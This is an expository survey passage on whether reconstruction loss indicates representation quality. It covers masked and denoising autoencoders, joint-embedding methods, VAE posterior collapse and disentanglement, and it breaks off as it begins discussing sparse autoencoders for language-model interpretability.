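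Balestriero and LeCun attribute this to spare capacity. In the background-and-label data, a second code unit likewise let the autoencoder keep the label without increasing the reconstruction error. In photographs, the detail that helps a classifier accounts for so little variance that a large code can include or omit it with hardly any effect on the loss.

The experiment shows that a user cannot infer accuracy from reconstruction loss alone. It doesn't show how much accuracy varies among autoencoders trained in the ordinary way, because the better model in each pair was trained on the same kind of labels used to test it. Xie and colleagues' models are better evidence of that variation because they were trained without labels, and those with lower validation loss usually performed better. Two models with equal loss can differ by 40 points in accuracy, but retraining the same autoencoder from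 different random weights is unlikely to produce such a gap.

Ghandikota extended the experiment to 586 masked autoencoders on Imagenette, with two encoder sizes, five decoders and three learning rates. The weight on the label error ranged from −1 to 1, and a negative weight rewards the model for predicting the labels badly. Among models with nearly equal validation error, accuracy varied by 55 to 65 percentage points. The correlation between error and accuracy was weak for every combination of encoder and decoder.

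Almost all of the spread comes from the label term, so this is weaker confirmation than it appears. Models with a positive weight on that term reached about 73% to 75%. Ordinary masked autoencoders, with a weight of zero, scored 9% to 11%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes and implausibly low for a trained encoder.

The likely cause is the probe. The thesis describes a linear classifier that trains together with the encoder on the weighted label error. If the reported accuracy comes from that classifier, a weight of zero would leave it untrained, and a negative weight would train it to give wrong answers. Ghandikota reports a sudden jump in accuracy at a weight of about 0.00005, which fits this explanation because that value is the midpoint between zero and the smallest positive weight tested.

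Balestriero and LeCun conclude that reconstruction needs guidance towards the features that matter. Labels can provide it, but most people who train an autoencoder do so because they have few labels. The alternative is to change the reconstruction task, for example by hiding part of the image. In *From Pixels to Components*, Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025) hide some of the principal components and train a model to predict them from the others. Its codes are better for classifying images than those of a model that predicts hidden patches.

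## Masking, denoising and predicting features instead of pixels

A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged copy of each input and learns to output the undamaged original. The damage can be random noise, or a mask that hides part of the input, as in a masked autoencoder. Copying the input would also copy the damage, so the loss is lowest when the code keeps features that survive the damage and help restore what it removed. The choice of damage partly determines what the code contains.

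### Gaussian noise

Take a direction in which the data have variance σ², and add independent noise with variance a. A linear autoencoder that keeps this direction multiplies the noisy coordinate by some number w. The average error along the direction is (1 − w)²σ² + w²a, which is smallest when w = σ²/(σ² + a). Compared with dropping the direction, keeping it lowers the loss by

gain = σ⁴/(σ² + a)

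Without noise, the gain from keeping a direction is its variance σ², and the autoencoder performs PCA. When Gaussian noise adds the same variance a to every direction, the gain still rises with σ², so the K best directions are still those of PCA. In the background-and-label data, noise with variance 1 lowers the background's gain from 9 to 8.1 and the label's from 1 to 0.5, so a one-unit code still keeps the background.

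Balestriero and LeCun prove that the best linear prediction of any labels from the code is the same at every level of additive Gaussian noise. They conclude that adding such noise cannot make reconstruction more useful for perception.

The proof assumes equal noise in all directions. If only the background received noise, its gain would be 81/(9 + a), which falls below the label's gain of 1 once a exceeds 72. The autoencoder would then keep the label, but the user would have to know which direction to add noise to. The proof also assumes that the classifier is fitted to clean codes with no penalty on its weights, so the classifier can undo any rescaling of the code.

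With a nonlinear decoder, even equal noise can change the ranking. Suppose the label is still +1 or −1, but the normally distributed background also has variance 1, and noise with variance 0.25 is added to both. With a linear decoder, the loss is 1.2 whether the code keeps the label or the background. A nonlinear decoder can move a noisy label towards the nearer of +1 and −1, which lowers the loss to about 1.07. It can't improve on 1.2 for the background, because the linear estimate is already the best one for a normal distribution. Keeping the label now gives the lower loss, so the theorem doesn't rule out a benefit from Gaussian noise in deep networks.

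### How masks change the ranking

Masking affects some features more than others, because some pixels are easy to infer from the rest. Suppose an image has five pixels. Four always have the same brightness, with variance 1 each, and the fifth varies independently with variance 5. A one-unit linear code can keep either the fifth pixel, with its variance of 5, or the brightness shared by the other four, which accounts for a total variance of 4.

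| Corruption | Loss if the code keeps the lone pixel | Loss if the code keeps the shared brightness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 |
| Gaussian noise with variance 1 | 4.83 | 5.8 |
| Mask hides each pixel independently, half the time | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Same, but the four equal pixels disappear together | 6.5 | 7 |

When the mask hides pixels independently, any visible pixel in the group reveals the shared brightness, but nothing reveals the lone pixel once it is hidden. Encoding the shared brightness then gives a lower loss than encoding the lone pixel. Masked autoencoders usually count only the error on hidden pixels, which increases this advantage because encoding the lone pixel then does not lower the loss at all. The advantage disappears if a single patch covers all four pixels.

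A mask that favors shared brightness helps when the label depends on a large object, but hurts when it depends on one small spot, such as a lesion in a medical scan. Patch size also matters because, in the linear model, hiding single pixels acts like adding noise in proportion to each pixel's variance. If all pixels have the same variance, the noise is equal in every direction and the PCA directions don't change.

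Balestriero and LeCun applied their closed-form solution to real images, with masks made of single pixels, 2×2 patches or 4×4 patches. They measured how much each mask changed the alignment between reconstruction and classification. For handwritten Arabic digits, where the alignment was already high, every mask except the single-pixel one reduced it. For CIFAR-100, masking improved the alignment, especially when the code had few units. The best patch size varied between datasets, so a user without labels would not know which to choose.

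These results are for a linear model, but masking also matters in deep networks. Balestriero and LeCun note that it raises the ImageNet accuracy of masked autoencoders from about 50% to 74%. Yang and colleagues changed only the size of the hidden blocks, from one patch to 2×2 patches, while still hiding 75% of the image. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an image by finding training images with similar codes, rose by 19 points on ImageNet. Depth-estimation error fell from 0.43 to 0.36. They think this is because a model can fill in a single missing patch by copying from its neighbors, without learning much about the scene. Blocks of 8×8 patches gave poor results, apparently because the hidden content became unpredictable.

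Larger blocks also make the reconstruction task harder, so a model trained on them could have a higher loss but a better code. Losses measured with different masks are not comparable, since each mask defines a different prediction task.

### Comparing codes instead of pixels

Joint-embedding methods have no decoder. They make two altered copies of an input, called views, and train the encoder to produce similar codes for both. An encoder that always output zero would do this perfectly, so the methods also need a way to keep the codes spread out.

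Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, solved linear versions of both approaches. In their joint-embedding model, the code units must be uncorrelated and have variance 1. Suppose the data have variance v along a direction, and the alterations (augmentations) add variance a. After rescaling to variance 1, the average squared distance between the codes of two views is 2a/(v + a). The two methods therefore rank directions differently:

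reconstruction: v²/(v + a)

joint embedding: v/(v + a)

Joint embedding scores a direction only by the share of its variance that survives the augmentation. If we multiply a coordinate and its augmentation by 4, v and a both grow by a factor of 16, so that share stays the same. The same change multiplies the direction's reconstruction score by 16.

Neither method can distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones, so the augmentations must disturb the irrelevant ones enough to lower their ranking. In the background-and-label data, suppose the augmentations add variance 1 to the label. For a one-unit code to keep the label, they must add the following variance to the background.

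| Label variance | Background variance | Needed for reconstruction | Needed for joint embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | More than 153 | More than 9 |
| 16 | 9 | None | More than 0.56 |

When the background is the stronger feature, reconstruction depends much more on the augmentations. Reconstruction learns the label without augmentations if the label is stronger, whereas joint embedding would learn the background instead if the augmentations left it unchanged.

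With one important direction, the crossover occurs where the irrelevant variance equals the important variance. With several important directions that the augmentations disturb equally, it occurs where the irrelevant variance equals the variance of the weakest important direction. Van Assel and colleagues show that reconstruction has the weaker requirement if every irrelevant direction has variance below the crossover, and joint embedding does if every irrelevant direction has variance above it. The theorem does not determine which method has the weaker requirement when some are above and some are below.

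The self-supervised models still need suitable augmentations when given more unlabeled data. A supervised linear model eventually learns to ignore the background because it is trained on inputs with the same label and different backgrounds. The self-supervised models have no labels to indicate that the background is irrelevant.

The theory assumes that important and irrelevant features occupy separate directions, and that the code has exactly as many units as there are important directions. A wider code could keep both kinds of feature. The theory also assumes that relevance is fixed, although a background that is irrelevant for naming an object may be essential for estimating depth.

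Van Assel and colleagues tested deep networks by corrupting ImageNet photographs with pixelation, noise or blur and measuring linear-probe accuracy. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, a masked autoencoder lost 25% of its accuracy on average, while two joint-embedding models, DINO and BYOL, lost 11% and 12%. These results fit the theory, but only loosely, because pixelation and blur remove information instead of adding an irrelevant feature, and BYOL used a different type of encoder from the other two models.

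Some joint-embedding methods also use masks. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the code of one part or view of the input from the code of another. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (2026) compared eight families of masks, ranked by how much of the hidden content remained unrecoverable. The four families with the most unrecoverable content reached 62.4% accuracy under a linear probe, and the other four reached 43.1%. Across the families, probe accuracy tended to rise with unrecoverable content (a rank correlation of 0.71), while a second probe tended to recover pixels from the code less accurately (−0.91). Codes that were better for classification therefore tended to be worse for reconstruction. Strip masks were an exception, because their codes lost pixel content without becoming better for classification. The size of the gap between the two groups is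 less certain than its direction, because there were only eight families and the line dividing them was drawn after the runs.

### A noisy linear system

*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko, 2026) tests whether pixel reconstruction is at fault whenever irrelevant features are strong, using a simulation in which the signal is known. The signal is four hidden numbers that rotate smoothly over time. Four distractor numbers change independently of the signal, each keeping 0.9 of its previous value at every step and adding random noise. A model receives 20 measurements, which are linear mixtures of signal and distractors plus a little noise, and compresses them into a four-number code. The score is the R² of a linear probe that predicts the four signal numbers from the code on held-out data.

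The first comparison was between JEPA, which here predicts the code of the next time step, and a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder with a random code. As the distractor grew stronger, JEPA's score stayed high while the autoencoder's fell to zero. But JEPA's training also included information about time that the autoencoder's did not. When Potapov and colleagues trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the next step as well, its score rose to between 10% and 20%.

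Random projections, which multiply the measurements by an untrained random matrix, scored higher than both autoencoders, so training for reconstruction produced a worse code than no training. When the distractor is strong, it supplies the four directions with the most variance, and a four-unit autoencoder learns exactly those. A random matrix isn't fitted to the data, so it keeps some of the signal by chance.

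PCA confirmed this explanation. The first four principal components scored about as badly as the variational autoencoder when the distractor was strong, but components five to eight scored higher than JEPA. The signal was still present in the lower-ranked components. A linear autoencoder with eight units would have kept all eight components, and with enough data a linear probe on its code could have recovered the signal.

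Potapov and colleagues then built an autoencoder that uses a wider code for reconstruction and learns to select the four most predictable units. It matched or beat JEPA at nearly all noise levels. It had trouble when the distractor was absent, because a unit that is always near zero is also easy to predict. The problem in this system was therefore the combination of reconstruction with a code too narrow for both signal and distractor.

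Most of these scores appear only in plots, and results varied considerably between runs. JEPA's success also depends on how the distractor was designed. Each distractor number keeps 0.9 of its previous value, so its current value predicts 81% of the variance in the next. This makes the distractor fairly predictable, and JEPA presumably found the signal because it was even more predictable. A slowly changing distractor, such as a fixed background in a video, could reverse the result.

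### Error and accuracy in trained autoencoders

The comparisons between reconstruction and joint embedding do not show whether a lower error means a better code when the objective stays the same. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) measured both error and linear-probe accuracy during training. In autoencoders trained without masks, the error on held-out images kept falling after probe accuracy had peaked. Accuracy peaked at epoch 16 for a convolutional network and after six epochs for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. In both cases, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation error would have given a worse code.

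This is stronger evidence than Kakati's similar finding, because these models have a decoder and are trained on ordinary reconstruction error. It also conflicts with the idea that longer training helps because an autoencoder learns useful detail last. In these unmasked runs, longer training improved the reconstructions but made the code worse for classification.

For masked autoencoders, *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) reports that reconstruction error predicted neither linear-probe nor fine-tuning accuracy. The study varied encoder and decoder depth, patch size and the share of the image that was masked. Larger encoders and decoders lowered the error, but many different settings gave similarly good accuracy. This result is partly unsurprising, because a model that must predict more of the image usually has a higher error. The comparisons of network depth are more informative because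 the task stays the same.

In Ghandikota's runs, the largest set, accuracy varied widely at nearly equal error. The rank correlation between validation error and accuracy ranged from −0.23 to +0.19 across the ten combinations of encoder and decoder. If a lower error reliably meant a better code, the correlation would be close to −1.

These correlations use many measurements from each trained model. For one combination, 80 runs produced 16,000 validation points, which is consistent with one per epoch for 200 epochs. The calculation therefore mixes differences between models with changes during training. It also treats repeated measurements of the same model as independent, which makes the reported p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵⁰, invalid.

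A more serious problem is that the probe apparently stayed untrained in the runs without labels, where accuracy was at chance. By comparison, the masked autoencoder tested by Van Assel and colleagues reached 62% to 65% on mildly corrupted images from 100 classes. If the probe was untrained, the large spans mostly reflect the difference between trained classifiers and untrained or deliberately mistrained ones, not the code alone. Fitting a new linear probe to every frozen encoder would show how much of the span remains.

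Ghandikota also advises users to choose a small decoder, based on a measure that adds up the accuracy spans over all error levels. This total was 100 to 132 for linear decoders and 710 to 1,395 for deeper ones, but the spans themselves were similar, at 56 and 64 points for the linear decoders and 61 to 65 for the deeper ones. Much of the difference in the total probably arises because the deeper decoders covered a wider range of errors, so the total is a poor measure of how far accuracy can vary at a given error.

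### Scaling up pixel prediction

The best evidence that loss and representation quality can improve together comes from large models. In *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models*, El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues (2024) trained the AIM models, which have 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. AIM is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each patch of an image from the patches before it, and its loss is the squared pixel error. It is not strictly an autoencoder, but it raises the same question of whether a lower pixel error means a better code.

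Validation loss and ImageNet accuracy improved together throughout training, and larger models did better on both. Average accuracy on 15 recognition tasks, with the encoder frozen, rose from 75.6% for the smallest model to 77.8% for the largest. When the training data varied, the lowest loss again coincided with the best average accuracy, and both came from adding ImageNet photographs to a collection of two billion web images. A model trained only on ImageNet began to overfit, and its validation loss rose.

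In all these comparisons, the objective and general design stay the same, and changes to model size, training time or data improve both measures. They do not show that loss can rank models with different objectives. For example, El-Nouby and colleagues found that a linear probe scored 70.0% when the model predicted pixels normalized within each patch and 67.5% when it predicted raw pixels. The two losses are on different scales, so comparing them would not have shown which model would do better on the probe.

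The most useful features may also come from a layer before the last. In the largest AIM model, ImageNet accuracy was 82.4% with features from the last layer and 84.0% with features from layer 20 of 32. Yang and colleagues found that the best features in a masked autoencoder also appeared as early as block 20 of 32. They suspect that its small decoder could not reconstruct pixels well enough alone, so the last part of the encoder did some of the reconstruction. Deepening the decoder from 8 to 32 blocks raised nearest-neighbor accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%. A decoder that was both deep and wide gave worse results, perhaps because it left too little for the encoder to learn.

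Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, examined how far the best model for pixel prediction is also the best for other purposes. They trained models to predict images of 32 by 32 pixels one pixel at a time. With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a larger model on less data or a smaller one on more. The study estimated how the best model size grows with the computing budget C under different measures of success.

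| Measure of success | Best model size grows as | Growth when C rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-prediction loss | C^0.55 | 12.6 times |
| ImageNet linear-probe accuracy | C^0.56 | 13.2 times |
| Quality of completed images | C^0.49 | 9.5 times |

Using the loss to decide how model size should grow would therefore lead to almost the same choice as using classification accuracy. For completing half-hidden images, however, using the loss would lead to a model that is too large and trained on too little data. The trends were also regular enough to forecast: Yan and colleagues predicted an accuracy of 46.39% with five times as much computing as in the earlier runs, and obtained 46.41%. They extrapolated from earlier accuracies, though, so the forecast does not show that one can calculate accuracy from the loss.

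Yan and colleagues' method improves predictably, but they estimate that it would need about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to reach 80% accuracy on ImageNet, roughly 2,000 times their figure for a masked autoencoder with comparable performance.

Among current models, whether predicting pixels or codes works better still depends on the task. Yang and colleagues' masked autoencoder Pixio, which also led in estimating depth, averaged 78.4% on four sets of robot-control tasks, compared with 75.3% for the joint-embedding model DINOv3. DINOv3 was better at classifying ImageNet photographs with a linear probe, though the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers fine-tuned the last block of each encoder. The ImageNet comparison also favors DINOv3 because ImageNet photographs made up about a tenth of its training data, while Pixio's training did not deliberately include any.

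Training data had a similar effect within Pixio. Training on ImageNet alone gave better object recognition than training on two billion web images, with nearest-neighbor accuracy on ImageNet of 77.2% compared with 59.5%. But it gave worse depth estimates, with an error of 0.40 compared with 0.32.

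## Variational autoencoders: good test scores with an unused or mixed code

The loss of a variational autoencoder (VAE) includes a term for the information in the code as well as the reconstruction error, but it can still be a poor guide to the code's quality. A model can reach the lowest possible loss with a code that contains no information about the input. The code can also mix the latent factors, even when it contains all the information about the input.

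### Distortion and rate

A VAE's encoder turns each input x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over codes, usually a normal distribution with a separate mean and variance for each unit. The decoder takes a code z sampled from this distribution and outputs a probability distribution p(x|z) over inputs. After training, users normally take the mean of q(z|x) as the code.

The loss also involves a distribution of codes that doesn't depend on the input, called the prior p(z). It is usually a standard normal for every unit. Training minimizes the sum of two averages over the data:

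distortion D = average of −log p(x|z)

rate R = average of KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Distortion (D) measures reconstruction error. If the decoder's distribution is normal with a fixed variance τ, D is the squared error divided by 2τ, plus a constant. The KL divergence in the rate (R) measures how far the distribution of codes for one input is from the prior, and it is zero only if the two are equal. The negative of D + R is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is never higher than the average log probability that the model gives to the data.

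In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) show that the mutual information between input and code lies between H − D and R, where H is the entropy of the data, D is the distortion and R is the rate. The total D + R therefore cannot fall below H. Any model whose total equals H is optimal, however it divides that total between D and R.

Suppose the data consist of two equally likely black-and-white pictures that differ in ten pixels. Their entropy is 0.693 nats, or one bit.

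| What the code contains | Rate | Distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which picture it is | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Which picture it is, with 10% errors | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The empty code reaches this total only with a strong decoder. An autoregressive decoder, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, has to guess the first of the ten pixels, which adds 0.693 nats of distortion. That pixel identifies the picture, so the other nine add none. A simpler decoder that treats the pixels as independent given the code would have to guess all ten, for a distortion of 6.93 nats. With that decoder, using the code lowers the total by 6.24 nats.

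Posterior collapse occurs when q(z|x) is the same as the prior for every input, which makes the code useless. It can also affect only some units. With a strong decoder, collapse does not raise the total loss and may even lower it slightly, because a real encoder's codes rarely fit the prior perfectly and the mismatch adds to the rate.

The full objective fails here, but distortion alone would rank the three codes in the table correctly, because it reaches zero only when the code identifies the picture. Distortion can still mislead when the decoders differ. The simple decoder has a distortion of 3.25 with the code that is right 90% of the time, while the autoregressive decoder has a distortion of only 0.693 with an empty code.

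### Collapse with a known latent variable

Alemi and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a hidden variable that takes one of two values, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Each observation is a noisy version of that value and contains 0.5 nats of information about it. The model was flexible enough to fit the data with or without the code, and it had effectively unlimited training data.

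The model trained on the ELBO reproduced the data distribution almost exactly, but its rate was 0.0002 nats and its codes for the two hidden values overlapped completely. When the same model was trained to minimize D + |0.5 − R|, which penalizes any departure of the rate R from 0.5, it fitted the data equally well, reached a rate of 0.4999, and separated the codes into two clusters that matched the hidden values. Dozens of runs from different random initial weights gave essentially the same results.

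The target of 0.5 nats came from knowledge of how the data were generated, and it cannot fully explain the success. With such a flexible decoder, a code containing 0.5 nats of information about the noise would have had the same loss, so the form of the encoder or the course of training presumably favored the hidden variable.

They also trained β-VAEs, which multiply the rate by a factor β, on MNIST digits. The 209 runs covered 12 architectures and values of β between 0.1 and 10. The table shows one architecture with a strong decoder.

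| β | Rate | Distortion | Total | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Same digit and stroke width, different details |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128.4 | Same digit in the same style |
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 160.8 | Nearly identical to the input |

The totals of the first two models differ by only 0.3 nats, although one code is empty and the other identifies the digit. The lowest total in all 209 runs was 80.2, from a model with a rate of zero, so choosing by ELBO would have selected a model that doesn't use its code. Choosing by distortion would have selected a model like the one in the last row, which reconstructs almost every pixel but generates very poor new digits.

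Alemi and colleagues consider the code with a rate of 6.2 closest to what representation learning should achieve. They judge the codes by the reconstructions and generated samples and do not test a classifier on them, so the experiment does not show that the codes with higher rates are worse for recognizing digits.

They recommend reporting rate and distortion separately and, with a strong decoder, setting β below 1. A suitable rate does not guarantee a suitable code. *Dueling Decoders* (2019) reports that VAEs with the same architecture and rate can retain different amounts of semantic information, and that none of the ELBO, distortion or rate predicts this amount well.

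### The linear variational autoencoder

Collapse can also have causes other than a strong decoder. In *Don't Blame the ELBO!*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) studied a VAE whose encoder and decoder means are linear. The decoder adds noise of variance τ, and the encoder uses the same variances for every input. The best such model performs probabilistic PCA, which describes the data as a few principal directions plus equal noise in all directions.

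If the data's variance σ² along a direction is larger than τ and a unit is available, the optimal model encodes that direction at a rate of ½ log(σ²/τ). If σ² is smaller than τ, the model represents the variation as noise and the unit collapses. In the background-and-label data, where the variances are 9 and 1, a VAE with two units has the following rates.

| Decoder noise variance τ | Rate for the background | Rate for the label |
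|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

With τ = 2, the label disappears from the code even though a unit is available to represent it. The mean code gives the same reconstruction as the linear autoencoder with a weight penalty of 2. The model thus drops any direction whose variance is below the noise variance, whether or not that direction matters for a later task.

Lucas and colleagues prove that the linear VAE's ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the exact likelihood. The exact likelihood has no rate term, which many researchers had blamed for collapse because it pulls q(z|x) towards the prior. Yet with τ fixed too high, maximizing the exact likelihood would make the model drop the same directions. If training also adjusts τ, these collapsed solutions become saddle points, since lowering τ improves the fit until encoding another direction is worthwhile.

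The ELBO also determines which direction each unit encodes, unlike the loss of a plain linear autoencoder. Mixing the units makes their remaining uncertainties correlated, and an encoder with a separate variance for each unit cannot represent that correlation. For the background-and-label data with τ = 0.5, rotating the code by 45 degrees raises the lowest possible total from 3.94 to 4.45 nats. The best linear VAE therefore assigns one principal direction to each active unit when the data's variances along those directions differ.

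### Collapse in deep networks

Lucas and colleagues then trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 code units on MNIST. They counted a unit as collapsed if its KL divergence was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of inputs. The table shows runs in which they also trained τ, starting from different values.

| Starting value of τ | Total D + R on training data | Rate | Collapsed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,022 | 74 | 74% |
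| 1 | 1,011 | 106 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 1,025 | 116 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 1,031 | 122 | 23% |
| 0.001 | 1,039 | 125 | 27% |

The totals for starting values of 10 and 0.1 differ by less than the variation between repeated runs, but the rate is more than 50% higher for 0.1. The model with the lowest total leaves nearly half of its units unused. Collapsed units are not necessarily a problem, since 200 units may be more than the data require. Lucas and colleagues did not test the codes on a later task.

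The linear theory predicts that the starting value of τ does not matter when τ is learned during training. It clearly did matter in deep networks, which suggests that training stopped at different local optima.

*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) extends the linear threshold to deep networks with normally distributed codes and decoder noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues predict that every unit collapses when βτ exceeds the largest variance of the data along any direction. Their experiments closely matched the predicted thresholds of 23.78 for shrunken grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs and 22.15 for pictures of clothing.

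Their proof shows when the collapsed solution is stable against small changes, assuming normally distributed data. The rule can fail for clustered data. Take 100 equally likely points, each on its own axis at a distance of 10 from the origin. The variance along any direction is at most 1, so with β = 1 and τ = 2 the rule predicts total collapse. But an empty code leaves a squared error of 99, which adds about 25 nats of distortion. A code that identifies the point would remove nearly all of that for a rate of about 5 nats. Training might still stop at the collapsed solution, but that solution would be far from optimal.

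Researchers are still working on collapse. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes how the units split into active and unused ones, which is both a sign of collapse and a cause of further collapse. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, define collapse separately for each data point and add a loss to control it. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still lists collapse as a difficulty in training the VAEs that compress images for generators.

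### Why the factors cannot be identified from the data alone

A code can avoid collapse and still be hard to use because each unit mixes several latent factors. A code is disentangled if each factor has its own unit, so that changing one factor changes only one number in the code. Researchers hoped that VAEs would learn disentangled codes without labels because the prior makes the units independent.

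In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that independence among the numbers in a code does not guarantee that each number matches a single factor. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible mixings leave their joint distribution unchanged, yet at almost every point, changing any one factor changes every number in the mixed code.

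We can construct such a mixture from two independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1. We convert each factor to the standard normal value with the same percentile, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. Rotation does not change the distribution of two independent standard normals, so the new numbers are also independent and uniform. But changing only the first factor, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5), changes both new numbers from 0.5 to 0.82.

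This goes further than the general invariance argument for reconstruction loss. A VAE's prior rules out most ways of scrambling the code because they would change the code's distribution, but the theorem concerns ways of mixing the factors that leave that distribution unchanged. A generator that first undoes the mixing produces exactly the same data, so even unlimited data would not be enough to identify the true set of factors.

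The linear VAE is consistent with this. Its ELBO singles out one set of axes because the encoder's uncertainty is restricted, and these are always the principal directions. If the true factors lie along other directions, the model will consistently find the wrong ones.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether VAEs find the factors in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets with known factors. Each model had ten code units. They scored disentanglement in six ways and compared the scores with quantities that need no labels, including reconstruction error, KL divergence and ELBO.

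Some correlations appeared, but no pattern held across datasets and scores. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement, and method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, so a model with a poor setting often beat one with a good setting because it had a better seed.

They then chose settings on a labelled dataset and applied them elsewhere. The chosen setting matched or beat a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed, 59.3% on a different dataset with the same score, and 54.9% when both the dataset and the score differed.

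It is less clear how much a mixed code matters for later tasks. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that more disentangled codes did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples. The definition of disentanglement is also unsettled, because the paper reports that a code that is disentangled by one score is not always disentangled by another.

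Recent work has not solved the selection problem. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) calls it a significant open problem and uses the true factors to tune its models. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) instead chooses settings where models trained from different seeds agree, because a low reconstruction loss is not enough.

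Agreement between runs does not show that a code is correct. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish codes that are consistent between runs from codes that match the true factors. Linear VAEs trained on data whose true factors do not lie along the principal directions would learn codes that agree with each other but do not match those factors.

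### Assumptions that make the factors recoverable

The theorem does not rule out success if the factors affect the data in a restricted way. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that, at every point, each factor moves the data in a direction perpendicular to the effects of the others. They also assume there are no interactions that appear only when several factors change together. They present the result as a challenge to the impossibility claim, but it is compatible with the theorem because it depends on these assumptions.

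Their approach also covers dependent factors, as long as every combination of values is possible. In their example, the position of a ball on a rectangular field could be described by two distances along the sides, or by a distance and an angle from the center. Both descriptions satisfy the perpendicularity condition, but the largest distances from the center are possible only towards the corners, so the rule favors the distances along the sides. On a ring-shaped track, the rule would favor the distance and angle.

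Nelson and colleagues assume instead that the process that generates the data from the true factors nearly preserves distances. If the decoder also nearly preserves distances and the reconstruction is perfect, the code can differ from the true factors only by a nearly rigid motion, such as a rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) can then find the rotation if the factors are independent and not normally distributed.

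| Result | How the factors affect the data | Condition on the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues, linear VAE | Linearly, in perpendicular directions | Uncorrelated, with different variances |
| Nelson and colleagues | Through a smooth map that nearly preserves distances | Independent, not normally distributed |
| Simon and colleagues, independent factors | In perpendicular directions at every point | At most one normally distributed |
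| Simon and colleagues, dependent factors | In perpendicular directions at every point | Every combination of values possible |

*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) likewise derives recoverability from how factors act on the data, without requiring them to be statistically independent.

These conditions help explain why VAEs sometimes disentangle factors anyway. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) shows that an encoder with a separate variance for each unit encourages the decoder to give the units perpendicular effects. This is the nonlinear counterpart of what happens in the linear VAE. The pressure applies only on average over the codes for an input, which may be one reason results vary so much between seeds.

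If the assumptions hold, a VAE may not be necessary. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to the codes of plain autoencoders trained on four image datasets. Their average modularity, which measures how far each unit encodes a single factor, was 0.65, compared with 0.39 without ICA and 0.59 for a β-VAE. The β-VAE was better at confining each factor to one unit, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.40. These are best-case results because the researchers used the true factors to select the models. On photographs of a real robot arm, the plain autoencoder with ICA had lower modularity than the β-VAE.

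They also applied ICA to the codes of an existing masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. The task was to tell whether an experiment had disabled a particular gene in cells from plates that the classifier had not seen. For the six genes tested, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) rose by between 0.01 and 0.07. The autoencoder did not change, so its reconstruction loss stayed the same.

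## Sparse autoencoders: good reconstruction with the wrong features

Another way to separate latent factors is to assume that only a few of them are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has many more code units than its input has dimensions, but only a few units can be active (nonzero) for any one input.

Researchers mainly use SAEs to interpret language models. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. An SAE learns to reconstruct these vectors. Researchers then look for a concept that each code unit represents, and some amplify or remove units to change what the model writes.

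### Activations as sums of features

The numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret directly, because a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation has two parts. The linear representation hypothesis is that the model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activation vectors. The superposition hypothesis is that the model has more features than dimensions. This works if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are active at once. An activation vector is then a sparse sum

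x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each fⱼ is a feature direction and most of the strengths aⱼ are zero. At the token "Canada", for example, the active features might include "country", "North America" and "starts with C".

An SAE's reconstruction has the same form. The decoder has one direction for each code unit, and the reconstruction is the sum of the active units' directions and a constant bias. If every direction matched one feature, and every unit were active exactly when its feature was, the code would be a readable list of concepts.

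The encoder gives each unit a score, then applies a rule that sets most scores to zero. TopK keeps the k largest scores for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a batch of inputs, k per input on average, so some inputs can have more active units than others. JumpReLU keeps every score above its unit's learned threshold. The table shows the results of the three rules for two inputs and three units.

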